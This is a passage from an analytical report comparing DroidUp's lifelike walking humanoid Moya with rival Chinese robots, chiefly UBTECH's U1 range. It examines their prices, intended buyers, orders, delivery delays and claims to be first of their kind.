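Factories are a more important market when measured by revenue. Manufacturing and logistics brought in 23% of humanoid revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, because industrial robots tend to be expensive. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids that year for 820 million yuan, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That averages about 760,000 yuan each. DroidUp is therefore unusual in asking non-industrial customers to pay more than a factory robot costs.

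Some of DroidUp's four planned uses are more common than others. Reception and entertainment are among the biggest uses of humanoids today. Elder care and listening to teenagers are not main categories in either firm's figures. Cheng reports that private homes received less than 0.8% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, or fewer than 150 robots. DroidUp's plan to sell to homes later is also normal.

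### Who is selling what to whom

| Maker | Product | Announced | Intended buyer | Price | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidUp | Moya, a lifelike walking robot | January 2026 | Reception, elder care, education, entertainment | About 1.2 million yuan (reported) | No delivery announced |
| UBTECH | U1 Lite (half body) and U1 Pro (full body) | May 2026; launched 30 June | Homes, showrooms, care | 119,800 and 169,800 yuan | UBTECH says deliveries have begun; no total published |
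| UBTECH | U1 Ultra, probably able to walk | May 2026; launched 30 June | Same range of uses, for wealthier buyers | 880,000 yuan (female), 990,000 (male) | Number delivered unknown |
| Digit | Xialan, a lifelike receptionist | In use by 2025 | Offices, exhibitions, shops | Not published | Number delivered unknown |
| Anywit | Expressive robot heads | By 2025 | Robot makers, education, reception, entertainment | Not published | Mass shipments planned for 2026 |
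| XPeng | IRON, with soft skin but no human face | November 2025 (current version) | Showrooms, tours, shops | Not published | Mass production planned for late 2026 |
| Honor | Running humanoid | Early 2026 | Not settled | None | No sale date |
| Zhejiang Humanoid | NAVIAI range | Funded January 2026 | Factories and industry | Not published | At work on production lines, according to the company |
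| AgiBot | X2, G2 and other models | 2025 onwards | Shows, tours, research, factories | Varies by model | 20,000 humanoids of all types built by September |
| Unitree | G1 | May 2024 | Laboratories, education, shows | From 99,000 yuan | Selling in the thousands |
| EngineAI | T800 | December 2025 | Factories, shops, public services | From 180,000 yuan | Taking orders since December 2025 |

Like DroidUp, Zhejiang Humanoid grew out of university research, but it makes robots for industrial work, whereas DroidUp plans to sell Moya for uses such as healthcare and customer service. Xiong Rong, a professor at Zhejiang University, founded the company with industrial partners in December 2023. Its robots assemble parts for Huawei and work in car making, power-grid inspection and petrochemicals. Gasgoo's *Led by Zhejiang University Professor, Humanoid Robot Company Just Secured 450 Million* reports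 a success rate above 99.99% on assembly lines, a figure that evidently comes from the company.

Investors have put far more money into Zhejiang Humanoid's industrial plan than into DroidUp. Zhejiang Humanoid raised 450 million yuan in its latest round and 2.2 billion over 18 months, about eleven times what DroidUp appears to have disclosed in total. This means that a professor's humanoid company could raise large sums in 2026 if it could show investors a production line. It doesn't prove that factories are the better market, since governments and industrial groups in Zhejiang had their own reasons to invest.

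The smartphone maker Honor has less clear plans, and does not appear to have set a price or a sale date. One of its robots won the 2026 humanoid half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, less than a third of the previous year's winning time. Honor also took second and third place, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). An Honor engineer suggested that the robot's cooling system and sturdy structure might later be useful in industry.

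Honor's win makes DroidUp's third place in the 2025 race a weaker credential, because the phone company has little history in walking robots yet beat every 2025 time by a wide margin. Rivals with enough money can evidently build reliable legs quickly, although a robot working in a hotel lobby doesn't need to cover 21 kilometres at speed.

AgiBot sells to a wide range of customers. Rental companies hire out its small X2 for shows, and other versions guide visitors or collect data. Its wheeled G2 works on electronics and car-part production lines. Unitree depends mainly on the small G1, which is strongest in research and education. Laboratories want a robot they can program and can afford to replace if it breaks, so they have little reason to buy Moya.

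EngineAI's T800 competes more directly for shops and public venues. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for ‘worker robot’* (2025) describes a 75 kg robot, more than twice Moya's weight, that EngineAI wants to sell to replace human labour at about a third of the cost. EngineAI's lead investor, the online retailer JD.com, is also on DroidUp's list of partners. JD has already opened a shop with EngineAI where five humanoids help the staff.

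The T800's starting price is similar to those of other full-size walking humanoids launched in 2025. LimX Dynamics' Oli cost about $22,000, Dobot's Atom $27,000 and Unitree's H2 $29,900. A venue that only wants a walking robot can buy one for roughly a sixth to an eighth of Moya's price.

### Companies that sell a face, or skin, but not both with legs

Digit, a Shenzhen company founded in March 2024, had a lifelike robot doing reception work before DroidUp showed Moya. KrASIA's *Shenzhen’s Digit raises funding to scale humanoid robots* reports that its Xialan robot was in government offices, business centres and exhibition spaces in 2025. Xialan has 29 powered degrees of freedom in its face and neck. The wig maker Rebecca also put it in shops to model custom wigs, a job that suits a lifelike head better than a metal one.

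Digit's founder, Shen Jian, largely agrees with Li Qingdu that robots that talk to people are technically more mature and commercially more promising than those that replace manual workers. But Shen disagrees with DroidUp about legs, naming stability and battery life as the biggest problems for two-legged robots. Another Digit robot, Xingxingxia, can use a wheeled base instead. It reportedly runs for more than ten hours, recharges itself and takes lifts between floors. DroidUp has not shown that Moya has any of these abilities, which are useful in an office building.

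Digit said it had orders worth at least 100 million yuan in 2025 from banks, power companies, universities and others, and expected to ship more than 1,000 robots by the end of that year. It is unclear whether it shipped that many. Digit's claims are as hard to check as DroidUp's, though Digit could name a shop chain that was using its robot.

Anywit makes and sells robot heads, the hardest part of a lifelike robot to get right. The head has 34 degrees of freedom, follows people with its eyes and matches its lips to its speech. According to KrASIA, Anywit has delivered some early educational robots and put robotic teachers in primary school classrooms, and it planned to ship standard heads in large numbers in 2026. It targets education, reception and entertainment, three of DroidUp's four markets.

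If Anywit's heads work well, they could be more of a threat to DroidUp than another complete robot. A company such as Unitree could buy a head, fit it to a body it already makes and have a rival to Moya without spending years developing facial expressions. The robot might look odd below the neck, though a uniform would cover much of its body.

The carmaker XPeng unveiled the current version of its humanoid robot, IRON, in November 2025, with soft skin over its whole body and a smooth display instead of a face. IRON's walk looked so natural that some viewers suspected a person was inside, so XPeng's staff cut open the covering on its leg to show the machinery. Although XPeng has its own factories, it also planned to start in showrooms, where IRON would guide visitors and help customers. Its founder, He Xiaopeng, said that robot hands wore out too quickly in factory work.

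IRON's fall in a Shenzhen shopping centre two months later showed that a graceful walk doesn't guarantee good balance. XPeng can put more robots in its own car showrooms and fix such problems there, whereas DroidUp has to persuade a customer to let it test robots on their premises.

Other companies sell robots for emotional interaction at much lower prices. Noetix's Bumi, a child-sized humanoid, costs less than $1,600, according to the Daily Maverick, which quotes Counterpoint as saying that such products focus on "intelligent and emotional interaction" and mobility. A Moya could cost more than 100 times as much. Bumi doesn't look like a real person, but it might be a sensible first choice for a school that wants to find out whether teenagers would talk to a robot.

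### UBTECH's U1: the closest rival

UBTECH announced its consumer brand, UWORLD, on 20 May 2026, began taking reservations for the U1 robot on 2 June and launched it on 30 June. The U1 is mainly for families, but UBTECH (2026) also lists reception, elder care, psychological support, tourism, exhibitions and education, which covers most of what DroidUp wants Moya to do.

UBTECH's U1 Lite, the lifelike robot reported in headlines at 119,800 yuan, is only half a body. Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026) lists the full-body U1 Pro at 169,800 yuan. The U1 Ultra costs 880,000 yuan for the female version and 990,000 yuan for the male version.

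The sources disagree about whether the Pro can walk. Humanoid.guide's catalogue entry *U1 Pro* lists it as two-legged with a speed of 4 kilometres an hour, but the entry is labelled "Not Verified". CFi's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026), which summarises stockbrokers' research, describes the Pro as a stationary companion that cannot walk by itself or do housework. The brokers' account is more convincing because it would also explain why the Ultra costs five times as much.

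UBTECH calls the Ultra "high-dynamic", which suggests that it walks, but most of the robots at the launch stood still or moved only their upper bodies, according to DoNews' *优必选周剑：超仿生机器人订单破万，最低11.98万起* (2026). The article concluded that UBTECH still had to prove the U1 could walk properly and operate reliably for long periods.

The female Ultra is therefore the fair comparison for Moya, which costs about 36% more. Their published specifications are very similar. UBTECH's full-size female model is 1.68 metres tall and weighs 35.2 kg, while Moya is reportedly 1.65 metres and 32 kg. UBTECH claims that the U1 can reproduce "up to 90%" of basic human movements, a figure that is no easier to interpret than DroidUp's 92%.

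DroidUp and UBTECH both charge far more for a lifelike walking robot than the combined price of a robot that walks and one that looks human. The T800, which walks, costs 180,000 yuan, and the U1 Pro, which looks human, costs 169,800, for a total of about 350,000. UBTECH asks at least 880,000 yuan for a robot that presumably does both, and DroidUp asks 1.2 million. The higher prices may reflect the difficulty of fitting strong legs into a slim, light body under skin. The companies may also expect to sell very few, or believe that the likely buyers are rich enough to pay more.

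If each robot worked 9,000 hours over five years, the purchase price would come to about 19 yuan an hour for a U1 Pro, 20 for a T800, 98 for a female Ultra and 133 for Moya. The U1's short battery life might keep it from reaching 9,000 hours.

### What UBTECH's 13,361 orders mean

Amazing Shenzhen (2026) reports that the 3,000-yuan deposit for a U1 was refundable. If customers had paid it on all 13,361 orders, UBTECH would have collected about 40 million yuan. Deposits are better evidence of demand than DroidUp's "intended orders", because customers have to put down money, even if they can get it back. But UBTECH has not said how many customers kept their orders after seeing the price, or how the orders divide between the three models. The number of Ultra orders would matter most to DroidUp, because those buyers are its potential customers.

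UBTECH's founder, Zhou Jian, hoped to deliver more than 10,000 robots in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *机器人女友来了！优必选重磅首发，最高售价99万元* (2026). Zhou argued that 100,000 to 200,000 yuan is not expensive for a robot that can do housework and provide companionship. The U1 Pro, the full-body model in that price range, doesn't do housework.

UBTECH promised to ship the first batch by mid-September. National Business Daily's *仿生机器人交付延期？优必选回应* (2026) reports that on 28 September the company's JD.com shop told a reporter the robot was still on pre-sale and had not shipped. The same morning, UBTECH denied reports of a delay and said it had begun delivering in batches. Both statements could be true if the first robots went to customers who had ordered elsewhere. UBTECH did not say how many robots it had delivered, and it does not appear to have published a figure since.

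UBTECH will probably deliver far fewer than 10,000 robots this year. The brokers estimate that 400 robots are 20–27% of the most it can deliver in 2026, which implies a limit of roughly 1,500 to 2,000. At that rate, at least 85% of the orders from June would wait until 2027 or later. The brokers blame a high rate of skin defects, an unsettled supply of special motors and a late start at a factory in Guangxi. DroidUp has less money than UBTECH to deal with skin defects, and UBTECH's trouble makes the June claim that Moya was ready for mass production more doubtful.

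### The car dealer's order

On 11 November 2026 UBTECH announced that Yongda, a luxury car dealer with showrooms across China, would buy 400 U1 Pros for delivery by the end of the year. It was the first large U1 order UBTECH had disclosed, according to National Business Daily. At the list price, the order is worth about 68 million yuan.

This is probably the most worrying news for DroidUp in 2026. Yongda wants the robots for demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, which is close to what DroidUp calls high-end reception. A robot that greets people beside a car has little need to walk. Yongda could have bought about 57 Moyas for the same money. Under the assumptions used earlier, a dealer would need to sell 36 extra cars a year to pay for a Moya, but only about five to pay for a U1 Pro.

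Yongda and UBTECH also plan to open a showroom for UBTECH's robots in Shanghai, so Yongda is partly a sales partner. It may be buying the robots to show and sell to wealthy customers, rather than because it has found them useful itself.

UBTECH's agreement with a China Telecom subsidiary, signed two days earlier, received even more attention. The two companies jointly aim to bring 100,000 robots to market over three years, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *优必选发力仿生机器人，三天两签渠道大单* (2026). The target covers wheeled humanoids as well as lifelike ones, and China Telecom has not ordered 100,000 U1s.

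According to the same article, a UBTECH vice-president, Jiao Jichao, had expected humanoids to need at least another eight to ten years to enter homes, a much more pessimistic forecast than DroidUp's two to three years. This seems inconsistent with UBTECH taking deposits from families, though Jiao may have meant robots that do housework. If UBTECH's early buyers are mostly businesses such as Yongda, the two companies will compete for the same customers much sooner than their different launch plans suggested.

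### Was Moya the first of its kind?

Lifelike robots that could walk existed before Moya. In March 2009, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology unveiled HRP-4C, a 1.58-metre, 43 kg humanoid with the face of a young woman. It walked on two legs and later appeared in fashion and dance shows. Its body was plainly mechanical below the neck, and it had nothing like modern conversational AI.

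Other parts of DroidUp's claim also have precedents. IRON walked in a full-body soft skin nearly three months before Moya, and Xialan, which has a lifelike face, was already receiving visitors. Makers of sex dolls had sold heated silicone bodies for years. Moya may be the first robot to combine a lifelike face, warm skin, two-legged walking and AI conversation. No earlier robot with all four is widely known, so this narrower claim would be reasonable.

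UBTECH calls the U1 the first full-size, ultra-lifelike humanoid designed for mass production. This claim is about manufacturing, so it doesn't contradict DroidUp's. Humanoid.guide's *UBTech prices U1 humanoid companion from about $17,600* advises caution because companies use "mass production" loosely and UBTECH had not mass-produced the U1 when it made the claim. Zhejiang Humanoid and Digit also advertise firsts. Nearly any robot can be called the first of its kind if the description is narrow enough, so a buyer would learn more from asking how many are working.

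### What a larger rival could copy

Warm skin is probably the easiest of Moya's features to copy. It needs heating elements, temperature sensors and enough battery power, and UBTECH already makes skin that senses touch. UBTECH's launch announcement did not mention heating, so warm skin seems to distinguish Moya for now, but rivals could add it to their next models if they thought customers cared about it.

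Moya's low weight looked more distinctive in January than it does now, because UBTECH's female model is only about 3 kg heavier. Moya may still walk more efficiently, given the record of DroidUp's founder, but DroidUp would have to publish the robot's battery life to show that. DroidUp has shown Moya walking in public, which UBTECH did not do with most of its robots in June.

Customisation is a better defence, because a small company may be willing to spend months on one customer's robot. Buyers of the U1 aren't allowed to develop their own software for it, according to its sales listing. However, UBTECH can make custom faces. It plans to donate 100 robots in 2026 that each recreate a particular person's face and voice. The intended recipients include older people living alone and, according to Cheng, parents who have lost their only child.

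DroidUp recommends Moya as a listener for teenagers, while JD.com's rules let only adults buy and use the U1. However, UBTECH's donation plan also covers children growing up apart from their parents. If those donations go well, UBTECH will have experience with young users, which DroidUp has not yet reported.

DroidUp would find it hardest to match UBTECH's size. UBTECH had revenue of 1.27 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, so it takes in about as much each month as DroidUp appears to have ever raised from investors. The brokers point out that Yongda's showrooms could also give U1 customers somewhere to try, rent or repair a robot. A hotel in Chengdu that bought a Moya, by contrast, might have to wait for a technician from Shanghai.
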